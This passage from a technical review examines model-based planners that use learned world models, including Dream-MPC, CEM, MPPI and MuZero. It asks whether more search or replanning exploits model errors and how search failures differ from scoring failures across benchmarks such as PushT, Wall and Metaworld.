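Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, does far less optimization. It takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each with one gradient step, and executes the first action of the best sequence before planning again. By default, it plans three steps ahead and penalizes plans whose value estimates disagree. It uses 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with thousands for the MPPI planner it replaces.

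Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and real returns on one task, Acrobot Swingup, in which a single motor swings up a two-part pendulum. They used a version built on Dreamer, another system that learns a model and a policy, which planned 15 steps ahead and had no uncertainty penalty. Over 30 test episodes, predicted returns differed little from real returns. They think this is probably because the horizon was short enough and the agent replanned at every step.

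The single gradient step is at least as plausible a reason, since it can't move a plan far from the policy's actions. Acrobot, like Cartpole, has only one motor, and Boney and colleagues found no exploitation in Cartpole either. The agent's average return was only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the test doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for highly successful plans. The result is good evidence that gradient-based planning can avoid exploitation when it changes plans only slightly, but it doesn't conflict with the reactor result, which came after 10,000 steps.

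Boney and colleagues warned that replanning can worsen exploitation, because each search starts from the last optimized plan and optimizes the same actions further. Dream-MPC largely avoids this by building each new starting plan from 90% fresh policy actions and 10% previously optimized ones.

Dream-MPC depends heavily on its starting plan. On Humanoid Run, a task with 24 action dimensions, its average return was 531, compared with 496 without the gradient step. When Spieler and Behnke started from 512 random action sequences instead of the policy's and took five gradient steps, the return fell to 7. When they removed the uncertainty penalty instead, the return was 524. With models from TD-MPC2, whose policy is weaker, Dream-MPC averaged 433 on eight control tasks, compared with 657 for MPPI and 367 for the policy alone.

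Spieler and Behnke also varied the number of gradient steps and the horizon on three tasks. Increasing either one sometimes lowered the real return. They suggest an inaccurate model may be responsible, particularly at horizons longer than those used in training. Without the predicted returns, it's equally possible that repeated fixed-size gradient steps overshot good plans.

### Exploitation or failed search?

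Telling exploitation from failed search requires both the predicted and the real result of the final plan. Few experiments report both.

| Experiment | Predicted result | Real result | Evidence of exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boney and colleagues, reactor | Good | Exceeded pressure limit | Yes |
| Boney and colleagues, single Half-cheetah plans | High reward | Lower reward | Yes, more with Adam than with CEM |
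| Boney and colleagues, Half-cheetah with replanning | Not reported | Adam failed | Unclear |
| Agrawal and colleagues, single PointMaze plans | Low cost with gradients | High cost with gradients | Yes with gradients, no with CEM |
| Agrawal and colleagues, success with replanning | Not reported | Gradients behind CEM on most tasks | Unclear |
| *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, long PushT plans | Low success | Not reported | No, the search failed |
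| Spieler and Behnke, Acrobot | Close to real return | Close to predicted return | No |
| Spieler and Behnke, more steps or longer horizons | Not reported | Sometimes lower | Unclear |

Local optima are a problem for gradient-based planners even when the model is good. Boney and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that can step with its left foot or its right, but fails with any plan halfway between the two. To avoid getting stuck, they started Adam from several plans, and on two robot-arm tasks they ran a few rounds of CEM first.

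Sampling planners can do worse than gradient-based ones when a plan has many numbers. Agrawal and colleagues planned human body movements with 48 numbers per action, and at the longest horizon CEM, a sampling planner, ended farther from the target pose than gradient-based planning. Spieler and Behnke's results for older planners are mixed. Grad-MPC, which is gradient-based, and PlaNet, which uses CEM, made the same number of model evaluations per decision. Grad-MPC had a lower return than PlaNet on Cheetah Run (438 against 535) and a higher one on Walker Run (382 against 228), and both had returns close to zero on two other tasks.

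In studies that compared predicted and real results for both gradient-based and gradient-free planners, the gradient-based ones exploited the model more on Half-cheetah and PointMaze. In the navigation task of *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, both kinds overestimated their results by almost the same amount. A wider gap between predicted and real results doesn't necessarily mean a worse plan, and it didn't in Liu and colleagues' maze.

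None of these comparisons appears to have matched the planners by predicted cost. Adam may simply have lowered the predicted cost further than CEM did, in which case a longer CEM search could open the same gap, as it did on Wall. A fairer test would stop both planners at the same predicted cost and then execute their plans. If the gradient-based plans had higher real costs, gradients would be leading the search towards worse model errors. If the real costs were equal, the gap would depend on the amount of optimization rather than the method.

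## Does replanning undo the harm?

The decline on Wall and the failed plan for the chemical reactor both come from experiments that used a single plan without replanning. Most agents replan after executing part of a plan. Replanning could undo the harm from searching too hard, but it could also add to it, because each new search often builds on the last.

### How replanning could help or hurt

Replanning reduces how long an agent acts on wrong predictions. If the planner imagines 30 steps and the agent executes five before replanning, the predictions for steps 6 to 30 still affect the choice of plan, but the agent observes the real state again before it takes those steps. Those later predictions also tend to have the largest accumulated errors. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can start its next search from there.

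The benefit of replanning depends on how much of each plan the agent executes first. In Huang's main tests on PushT, the agent completes its whole plan before it looks again, which leaves time to replan only once.

The argument on the other side is that planners usually start each search from what remains of the previous plan, so the optimization continues from one decision to the next. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, describes a typical scheme. A plan has five blocks of five commands. The agent executes the first block, and the next search starts from

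$$(a_2,\; a_3,\; a_4,\; a_5,\; 0)$$

where $a_j$ is the $j$th block of the old plan and the last block is filled with zeros. If a planner runs $J$ rounds per search, plans $H$ blocks and executes $k$ of them each time, a block can go through about $JH/k$ rounds before the agent executes it. With eight updates per decision, Chen's planner can update a block 40 times. The robot-arm planner of Alrasheed and colleagues runs only three rounds per decision, but with a 30-step plan and replanning at every step, it can refine an action for 90 rounds. That is three times the 30 rounds that LeWM's planner spends on a PushT plan.

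Boney and colleagues warned that replanning can worsen exploitation because it continues the optimization. But replanning differs somewhat from one long search, because the planner scores the remaining actions from a newly observed state. Suppose a plan scored well because the model wrongly predicted that the agent would get through a door. Once the agent has failed to get through, the rest of the plan scores badly and the search is likely to abandon it. If the wrong prediction is about a later step, the plan still scores well and the search can keep exploiting the error.

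When each search is short, carrying the plan over to the next decision can help a lot. Chen tested this on 216 combinations of scene, model and horizon, and the planner solved 140 with the carried-over plan and 63 without it. The warning concerns planners that already search hard at every decision, and this result isn't evidence about them.

Replanning also can't correct a misleading score, because every new search repeats the mistake. *Aim Short to Reach Far* proves this with an agent that moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $s = 2$. Each action moves it forward by at most 1/8, and a plan has five actions. The squared distance to the goal is

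$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

At $s = -1$ this distance is 18. The farthest a plan can reach is $s = -0.375$, where the distance is 20.5, and the distance is also greater than 18 at every point in between. The planner therefore stays still at every decision, although its model is exact and its search always finds the best-scoring plan.

The same paper found a similar problem with trained LeWM models and goals 100 to 150 actions away. CEM replanned after at most five actions, with 30 rounds per search, and succeeded in 9.2% of episodes on average over four tasks. Aiming at nearer targets from recorded trajectories raised the average to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of search towards a nearer target worked better than 30 towards the final goal.

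### A second plan on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom

Tian and colleagues ran CEM both ways, once with a single plan and once with the replanning procedure released for each benchmark.

| Task | One plan, 30 rounds | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 88% |
| Cube | 64% | 70% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 85% |

Replanning accounts for only part of the 49-point gain on Wall. The released procedure for Wall limits each search to 10 rounds, so it stops before the decline, and the first of these shorter searches already solved 54% of the problems. About 15 of the 49 points therefore come from stopping earlier, and the other 34 come from the second plan.

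The second plan's net gain is still impressive, at about three quarters of the problems that the first plan failed. But the first plan came from a 10-round search, so the result doesn't show whether replanning can recover from a search that has gone on too long. Testing that would require replanning on Wall with 30 rounds per search, which Tian and colleagues don't report.

Replanning recovered a much smaller share of the failures on Cube (about a sixth) and TwoRoom (about a third). A second plan also gives the agent more time to act, so some of the gain might have occurred even without a fresh observation.

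Model errors probably still lower the success rate on Cube even with replanning. When Tian and colleagues kept the same model but penalized plans whose actions didn't match the predicted movements, success with replanning rose from 70% to 81%. The penalty may also have improved the search in other ways, so we can't attribute the full 11-point gain to reduced exploitation of model errors.

### Changing the search at one decision

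Chen's matched experiment on eight PushT scenes and two related models controls for the agent's history, which ordinary comparisons with replanning can't do. After the same ten commands, the planner gets 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next decision only. It keeps the lowest-cost plan it has scored, so extra updates should only lower the predicted cost.

Successes fell from 9 of 16 to 8 and then 7, and the extra updates rescued none of the seven cases that failed with 4. Both losses came from the same scene:

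| Model | 4 updates | 8 updates | 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official LeWM | cost 19.7, success | cost 10.3, failure | cost 10.3, failure |
| Related model | cost 21.7, success | cost 21.7, success | cost 7.5, failure |

With both models, the outcome changed exactly when the planner found a plan with a lower predicted cost. Chen illustrates a failed run that used the official model and 12 updates. The T-shaped block ended in a pose similar to the one in the successful run, and its angle was within tolerance, but the run failed because the combined position error of the pusher and block was too large.

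This is very little evidence. The two losses came from closely related models on the same scene, so they amount to roughly one observation. With one affected scene in eight, a 95% confidence interval for the share of scenes where the extra updates matter runs from under 1% to about 53%.

Chen also doesn't establish the cause. The model may have mispredicted, the distance between image features may have been a poor guide to success, or the agent may have responded badly to the new situation in its later decisions. The experiment does show that replanning doesn't always repair the damage, because the agent had up to 40 commands and several more searches to recover.

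### Changing the search at every decision

Other experiments changed the search budget for whole episodes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran CEM with frozen JEPA-WM and DINO-WM models on 144 episodes per task. The small search had 5 rounds of 64 candidates, and the large one had 30 rounds of 300. The agent had 30 steps per episode and either executed one 30-step plan or replanned every five steps.

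| Task | Model | One plan: small → large search | Replanning: small → large search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 61.8% → 77.1% | 89.6% → 91.0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 56.9% → 75.0% | 82.6% → 85.4% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 12.5% → 67.4% | 36.1% → 68.1% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 16.7% → 61.8% | 41.0% → 68.8% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 27.1% → 73.6% | 54.9% → 87.5% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 16.0% → 64.6% | 31.9% → 72.9% |

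The larger search did better in all twelve comparisons, though it always helped less with replanning. On PointMaze with replanning, it barely helped. The experiment tested only two budgets, so it can't rule out a peak between them, like the one Tian and colleagues found at round 11. The single-plan result for DINO-WM on Wall, 64.6%, is also much better than the 39% Tian and colleagues found, possibly because the two groups used different DINO-WM weights.

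Replanning gives the agent new observations, but it also increases the total amount of search, since the agent searches six times instead of once. Zhang and Li separated the two effects on PushT by giving a single plan as much search as the six smaller searches combined. The single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning. In that test, a thorough search at the start helped more than five fresh observations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra search on one plan mainly exploits model errors.

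Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, found more mixed results. They tested five kinds of world model on up to four tasks each, 16 combinations in all. For each combination, they used practice episodes to find a smaller search budget that was probably no more than two percentage points worse than the full one. They then compared the two budgets on 100 new episodes. The full search did better in four combinations, the smaller search in eight, and they tied in the other four.

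Most of the differences were five points or less, which chance could easily produce with 100 episodes. All five models did slightly better on Cube with less search, by 2 to 5 points, and Cube is also where Tian and colleagues found a small decline in single plans. The agreement is suggestive, but the comparison somewhat favours smaller budgets because Li and colleagues looked for ones that worked well.

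On Reacher, an agent using the INTACT model succeeded in all 100 episodes when each search scored 300 candidates, but in only 85 when it scored 9,000. All 15 episodes whose outcome changed went from success to failure, which would almost never happen by chance. Li and colleagues don't investigate the cause. INTACT's search starts from actions proposed by a trained network, so a longer search may have moved away from plans that were already good.

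Huang's trials with LeWM on PushT, described earlier, fit the more common pattern of improvement followed by a plateau.

### What whole-episode success can hide

Most benchmarks report only whether the agent eventually succeeded with replanning, so a planner can score well even if many of its searches end in bad plans. On Wall, the penalty that Tian and colleagues added raised the success of the first plan from 54% to 66%. After the second plan, the two planners were almost level, at 88% and 89%, so the final figures alone don't show the first plan's improvement.

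Giving the agent more attempts can make the harm from searching too long harder to detect in its success rate over a whole episode. Suppose each plan succeeds independently, and searching too long lowers its chance of success from 60% to 50%. With two attempts, the episode success rate falls from 84% to 75%, which a large benchmark could detect. With six attempts, it falls from 99.6% to 98.4%, which would look like noise. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that keeps making the same mistake will recover less often than this.

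Zhang and Li's PointMaze results show that success with replanning can stay stable even when the model ranks plans poorly. JEPA-WM with replanning succeeded about 90% of the time with both the small and large search budgets. They then executed all the candidates from the last round of a single search. After the small search, at least one candidate worked in 130 episodes, but the lowest-cost candidate worked in only 81. After the large search, the lowest-cost candidate did no better than one picked at random from the same round (75.7% against 76.9%). They recommend also reporting success without replanning and directly measuring how well the model ranks plans.

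The rules for counting a success matter too. Huang's simulator ends an episode as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so a plan that reaches the goal counts as a success even if its later steps would have moved the agent away. Zhang and Li check only the last step, so they would count the same plan as a failure.

Success over the whole episode may still be the right measure for someone who only wants to use the agent, provided the agent can recover from a bad plan. In a simulated maze, a bad plan wastes only a few steps. But if Boney and colleagues' reactor plan had run on a real plant, the pressure might have exceeded its safety limit before the next search could correct it.

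## When does more search help instead?

A plan can fail because the planner searched too much or too little. On Wall, Tian and colleagues' planner found working plans and then abandoned them, while Zhang and Li's planners succeeded more often with the larger search in every comparison. Jia and colleagues developed a test that distinguishes failures that more search might fix from those caused by the model's scores.

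### Scoring a known solution

The test needs an action sequence that solves the task. For PushT, Jia and colleagues replayed 30 steps of a recorded demonstration in the simulator and used the last frame as the goal, so the recorded actions solve the task by construction. They then ran CEM to plan towards that goal without giving it those actions. When CEM's plan failed, they compared the predicted cost of the recorded actions with the lowest predicted cost among CEM's candidates.

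A failure counts as a search failure if the known solution has a lower predicted cost than the best candidate the search found, and as a scoring failure otherwise. In one PushT failure, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091, while the best of 900 recorded candidates had 0.33, so this was a search failure.

For Wall, the researchers wrote a path through the door. For Metaworld, they used actions from an expert program, and for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, they used human demonstrations. V-JEPA-2-AC is a larger world model trained on recordings of real robots.

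| Task | Model | Failed plans | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

Keeping the arm still solved 69 of the 90 RoboCasa tasks, so the Metaworld result is more informative. The known Metaworld solutions have a real cost of zero, but DINO-WM predicted a median cost of 0.58 for them. It predicted a median of 0.32 for CEM's lowest-cost candidates, whose real median cost was 0.63. In one door-opening task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open the door as far as in the goal image, but the door opened much less.

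The cost formula itself worked well on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images actually reached in the simulator, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94). When they applied it to the model's predicted images, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

Some of that difference may come from selection, because the comparison included plans that CEM had chosen for their low predicted cost. But on RoboCasa, the researchers also ranked 50 demonstrated action sequences per task, which no search had optimized. On these sequences, DINO-WM's cost ranked a success above a failure 89% of the time when computed from real outcomes and 55% when computed from predictions. So the predictions distinguished successes from failures poorly even without search.

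A longer search doesn't always fix a search failure. Tian and colleagues found that success on Wall fell after round 11, yet most of the failures in the table are search failures. Both results can be true because extra rounds of CEM may replace a working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost, without ever sampling the region that contains a working plan with an even lower predicted cost.

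### Four times as many candidates

Jia and colleagues tested a larger search on PushT and Metaworld by raising the number of candidates per round from 300 to 1,200. They kept the number of rounds the same and executed each plan without replanning.

| Task | Model | Successes | Median predicted cost | Median real cost | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 62 → 70 of 96 | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 0.51 |
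| PushT | JEPA-WM | 68 → 70 of 96 | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 45 → 43 of 112 | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 27 → 34 of 112 | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 | −0.02 |

The last column gives the correlation between predicted and real improvements across tasks. Before measuring the real costs of the larger search, they correctly predicted for both models that this correlation would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

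They conclude that a larger search lowers real costs only where failures come from search, but the evidence is clear only for DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM, the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.10 to 0.61. JEPA-WM also gained more successes on Metaworld than on PushT, although chance could explain the Metaworld gain (p = 0.21). Even with DINO-WM, the real cost fell in only 56 of the 96 PushT tasks.

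The larger search also did no clear harm on Metaworld, where it gained 11 successes and lost 13 with DINO-WM. On 28 development tasks, cutting the candidates from 300 to 30 per round lowered successes from 13 to 9 with DINO-WM and from 11 to 8 with JEPA-WM. Even the smallest search found plans that the model scored better than the known solution. So when a planner fails because of scoring, more search is unlikely to fix the problem, and less search may not either.

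Within PushT, the type of failure didn't predict which plans the larger search would fix. Across the two models, it fixed 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, or about 30% of each, though ten scoring failures are too few for a reliable comparison. It also failed 9 of the 130 tasks that the smaller search had solved. Some of the benefit may have come from a second attempt with different random samples.

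A larger CEM run changes both how many candidates the planner has and where it samples them. To isolate the effect of the number of candidates, Jia and colleagues executed a fixed set of plans for each task and let the model choose from random subsets of different sizes. On PushT, when a subset contained a successful plan, the model nearly always chose one.

On Metaworld, the fixed set contained 30 demonstrated sequences per task, and at least one worked in 95% of tasks. Choosing by real outcomes solved 80% of tasks, choosing with DINO-WM solved 50%, and choosing at random solved 45%. Adding candidates raised success from 47% to 63% on the tasks where the model ranked the sequences best, and lowered it from 42% to 32% on those where it ranked them worst. This shows that a larger pool can hurt, but the comparison is partly circular because the tasks were grouped by how well the model ranked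 those same sequences.

### Better candidates instead of more

If a planner fails because it never tries a good plan, giving it one should help without any change to the model or the score. Jia and colleagues tested this with recorded demonstrations. For each task, they retrieved the 100 action sequences whose start and end positions best matched the agent's current position and its goal. They either added these to CEM's final candidates or used them to replace 100 of the 300 random candidates in the first round, which is called a warm start.

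| Planner on PushT | Plans scored | DINO-WM successes (of 96) | JEPA-WM successes (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 9,000 | 62 | 68 |
| CEM, four times the candidates | 36,000 | 70 | 70 |
| iCEM | 9,000 | 71 | 78 |
| CEM, demonstrations added at the end | 9,100 | 78 | 82 |
| CEM, warm start | 9,000 | 80 | 79 |

Adding demonstrations at the end of CEM's search solved 30 more tasks across the two models, all of which had been search failures, and lost none. On Metaworld, the same method made almost no difference, because it selected a demonstration in only one of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM. These results support the diagnosis better than the larger search does, because the method leaves CEM's search unchanged and selects a demonstration only when the model scores it better than every final CEM candidate.

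iCEM did at least as well as the quadrupled search with a quarter of the evaluations.

The demonstrations also gave the planner extra help with getting the pusher to its target, which is one part of the official PushT test, because the retrieval used that target to choose them. When Jia and colleagues matched demonstrations only by starting state, adding them gained three and four successes instead of 16 and 14. A version of CEM that sampled only plans ending with the pusher at its target solved 75 and 80 tasks without demonstrations. Much of the search problem on PushT was therefore getting the pusher, rather than the block, to the right place.

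### Model accuracy where the search goes

The difference between PushT and Metaworld could come from the tasks. To test the effect of model accuracy directly, Jia and colleagues kept the same PushT tasks and planner but reduced the numerical precision of the model's predictor. They classified CEM's failures on 32 development tasks and ran the warm-started planner on 96 new ones.

| Precision | DINO-WM: share of failures due to scoring | JEPA-WM: share of failures due to scoring | DINO-WM: warm-start successes | JEPA-WM: warm-start successes |
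|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The shares at full precision come from fewer than ten failures per model, but the overall change is too large to be noise. Making the model less accurate turned search failures into scoring failures on the same tasks. The two models became unreliable at different levels of precision, so the type of failure isn't a fixed property of the task.

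This experiment shows that model accuracy affects why plans fail. It is reasonable to infer from the PushT and Metaworld results that accuracy also determines whether more search helps, but this experiment didn't test that, because it didn't compare search budgets at each level of precision. Rounding errors may also differ from the errors of an ordinary trained model, which tend to be larger far from the training data. On RoboCasa, for example, prediction errors were larger for plans whose actions were less like those in any demonstration, with rank correlations of 0.39 for DINO-WM and 0.56 for V-JEPA-2-AC.

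Changing where the search starts can matter as much as changing the model. On Metaworld, with the same number of evaluations, the warm start raised successes from 45 to 88 of 112 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 72 with JEPA-WM. Jia and colleagues had predicted no significant change for DINO-WM because all its failures were due to scoring. The warm-started search reached predicted costs as low as ordinary CEM's, but it stayed near the demonstrated actions, where a low predicted cost usually meant success.

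A model can therefore be accurate enough to guide a search in one region but not in another. The experiment used a single search budget, so we don't know whether a longer search would leave the region where the model is reliable.

Improving how a model ranks recorded plans may not be enough either. For RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues tried a new score that compared a plan's predicted change, relative to standing still, with the change needed to reach the goal. With DINO-WM, the new score raised the chance of ranking a successful demonstration above a failed one from 55% to 77% on development tasks. But CEM still found plans that the new score overrated, and it solved 74 of the 90 test tasks with the new score and 75 with the old one.

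When the model's choices were unreliable, ignoring the model sometimes worked better than searching through it. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, executing the average of the 30 nearest demonstrations solved 127. The warm-started planner solved 100 with DINO-WM and 102 with JEPA-WM, and using the models to choose among the same 30 demonstrations solved 84 and 87, respectively.

Averaging did badly on tasks that need a precise path. On Wall, it solved 3 of 64 tasks, compared with 59 for the warm start, because the demonstrations passed through the door at different times. Averaging also relied heavily on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. Without that information in the retrieval, its Metaworld successes fell from 127 to 13.

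### Distance to the target

*Aim Short to Reach Far* most clearly tests how the planner's target affects the value of more search. For goals 100 to 150 actions away, it varied the number of CEM rounds and gave the planner one of three targets: the final goal, a nearby target proposed by a trained network, or a nearby frame from a recorded trajectory.

The table shows success rates over 128 episodes per task. Every round scored 300 candidates.

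| Task | Target | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Final goal | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Cube | Learned | 11.7% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Cube | Recorded | 10.9% | 36.7% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| PushT | Final goal | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| PushT | Learned | 3.9% | 44.5% | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| PushT | Recorded | 3.1% | 43.8% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Reacher | Final goal | 16.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
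| Reacher | Learned | 48.4% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 54.7% |
| Reacher | Recorded | 59.4% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 75.8% |
| TwoRoom | Final goal | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| TwoRoom | Learned | 34.4% | 46.9% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| TwoRoom | Recorded | 7.0% | 37.5% | 43.0% | 46.9% |

Increasing search from 1 to 30 rounds raised average success by about 4 percentage points when the target was the final goal, 31 with learned targets and 40 with recorded ones. The model and search settings were the same, so the choice of target made the difference. Little or no gain with a distant goal is therefore not good evidence that the model is too inaccurate to benefit from more search.

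Distance may be only part of the explanation, because the nearby targets also pointed the planner along a useful route. On PushT, when the planner used the final goal and 30 rounds, 100 of its 125 failures ended with the agent and block almost stationary. In all 89 successes with recorded targets, the agent took a detour that noticeably increased the error relative to the final goal before it succeeded.

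With recorded targets and 30 rounds, average success was highest for targets three actions ahead, at 69.9%. It was 43.0% for targets one action ahead, 59.8% for five and 54.1% for ten.

The distance to the goal can also change why a planner fails. Jia and colleagues doubled it on 32 PushT tasks and lengthened the planning horizon to match. With DINO-WM, 13 of 25 failures were then due to scoring, compared with 3 of 20 on their 64 tasks at the original distance. This fits the idea that prediction errors build up over longer plans. With JEPA-WM, however, 18 of 19 failures at the doubled distance were still due to search.

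### How much the planner already searches

Most of the benefit of more search in *Aim Short to Reach Far* came in the first 10 rounds. With recorded targets, average success across the four tasks rose from 20.1% after 1 round to 60.7% after 10, and was 59.8% after 30. With learned targets, the corresponding rates were 24.6%, 56.7% and 55.7%. The measured benefit of 30 rounds is therefore large relative to 1 round but absent relative to 10. The baseline planner's performance in *IMWM* was also nearly flat between 15 and 60 rounds, a range that excludes the early rounds.

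Although these averages don't show it, successes on Reacher fell between 10 and 30 rounds, from 110 to 97 of 128 with recorded targets and from 81 to 70 with learned ones. Reacher also had a high adversarial rate in Tian and colleagues' experiments, so the decline may be real. But it largely disappeared when the experimenters first moved the arm away from its recorded starting position. In those trials, success rose from 75.4% to 78.9% with recorded targets and fell only from 60.5% to 59.0% with learned ones.

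Comparing results episode by episode shows more clearly how much of a difference is noise. Li and colleagues did this on Cube with PRISM, a world model that plans with a variant of MPPI. They ran several smaller searches and a full search of 9,000 candidate plans on the same 100 development episodes. The full search succeeded in 85 of them.

| Plans scored per search | Successes | Solved only by the smaller search | Solved only by the full search |
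|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 | 10 | 12 |
| 600 | 92 | 13 | 6 |
| 1,200 | 89 | 12 | 8 |
| 2,400 | 91 | 10 | 4 |

The full search lost more episodes than it gained in three of the four comparisons. The largest net loss was seven episodes, against the search of 600 plans, but an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Between 14 and 22 episodes changed outcome in each comparison, even though overall success rates were similar. A single episode that succeeds or fails because of more search is therefore weak evidence about its usual effect.

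The point at which more search stops helping also varies by task. For LeWM, Li and colleagues selected a reduced budget that was 13% of the full one on Cube and 80% on Reacher. On PushT with Fast-LeWM, a faster version of LeWM, their chosen budget of 2,400 plans was too small. The planner succeeded in 89 of 100 new episodes with that budget, compared with 95 with the full search. These experiments varied the budget directly, so they are good evidence that the benefit of more search depends on how much the planner already searches, but they don't show why some tasks need so much more search than others.

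## Does search guided by a trained policy decline in the same way?

Jia and colleagues' planner did much better when its search started from demonstrated actions. A trained policy, a network that proposes actions directly, can provide good starting points without looking up demonstrations. Planners use policies in three main ways:

- In tree search, the policy's probabilities determine which actions the planner explores most.
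- In MPPI, the policy supplies some of the candidate plans and random sampling supplies the rest.
- In proposal selection, the policy supplies every candidate, and the learned model only chooses among them.

A policy might prevent a decline like the one on Wall because it tends to propose actions like those in the training data, where the model should be most accurate. But it also reduces the number of plans the planner considers, and if that were its only effect, stopping an ordinary search early would work just as well.

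### How MuZero searches

The best-known planner of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest value of

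$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average predicted return of earlier simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability the policy gives that action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the learned model predicts the reward and the next state, a value network estimates the later rewards, and the search updates the averages along the path. MuZero then chooses its real move according to how many simulations tried each action.

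CEM keeps the highest-scoring candidates, whereas this search averages scores and counts visits. A single overrated future therefore affects the decision less, unless the search keeps running more simulations through it.

### More simulations in Go and Atari

In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. When they let the trained agent search for up to 10 seconds per move, it still played about as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches with the exact rules of the game.

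On 57 Atari games, where training used 50 simulations per move, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then stayed roughly level and fell only slightly in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. The average could hide larger declines in individual games, because a few games with very high scores dominate it. In their main results, MuZero's mean score was 4,999% of a human player's, and its median was 2,041%.

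The plateau may also have a simpler cause. MuZero trains its policy to imitate the results of its searches, so a well-trained policy may leave little for further search to improve. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by turning search off after training. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0% and full MuZero 100%, the policy alone scored 88% to 100% on six tasks. It scored only 56% in Go on a small board and 33% on Acrobot, so more search has the most room to help on tasks like these.

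### The same search with an exact simulator

Hamrick and colleagues trained ten agents on each of seven tasks, using 10 to 50 simulations per decision, then froze the networks and tested them with up to 625 simulations. They also repeated the test with the exact simulator in place of the learned model, a control that most studies of planning strength lack. They kept the trained policy and value networks, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of errors in the learned model's predicted states and rewards.

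With the learned model, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower at 625 simulations than at the normal budget. With the simulator, larger budgets raised the median by about 2 points. For comparison, searching at the normal budget had added 7.4 points over no search.

The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. A positive value means scores tended to rise with more search.

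| Task | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 (not significant) | 0.48 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.76 |
| Hero (Atari) | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |

The correlation was higher with the simulator on all seven tasks, which is good evidence that model errors reduce the benefit of search. The evidence that these errors make search harmful is weaker, because only Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, had a significant negative correlation. Minipacman's ghosts also move partly at random, which MuZero's deterministic model can't represent.

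The simulator also had an unfair advantage on Ms. Pacman, where scores more than doubled at 625 simulations. It tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't see.

The clearest declines came when the agents faced unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply, while with the simulator they didn't begin to fall until 3,125.

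Hamrick and colleagues attribute the later decline to errors in the value and policy networks, which had learned from other mazes. Mispredicted states can't be the cause, because the simulator makes no such errors. A planner can therefore exploit errors in a learned value estimate even when it predicts the result of every move correctly. Replacing the learned model with the simulator delayed the decline by a factor of about 25 but didn't prevent it.

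### Searching without the policy

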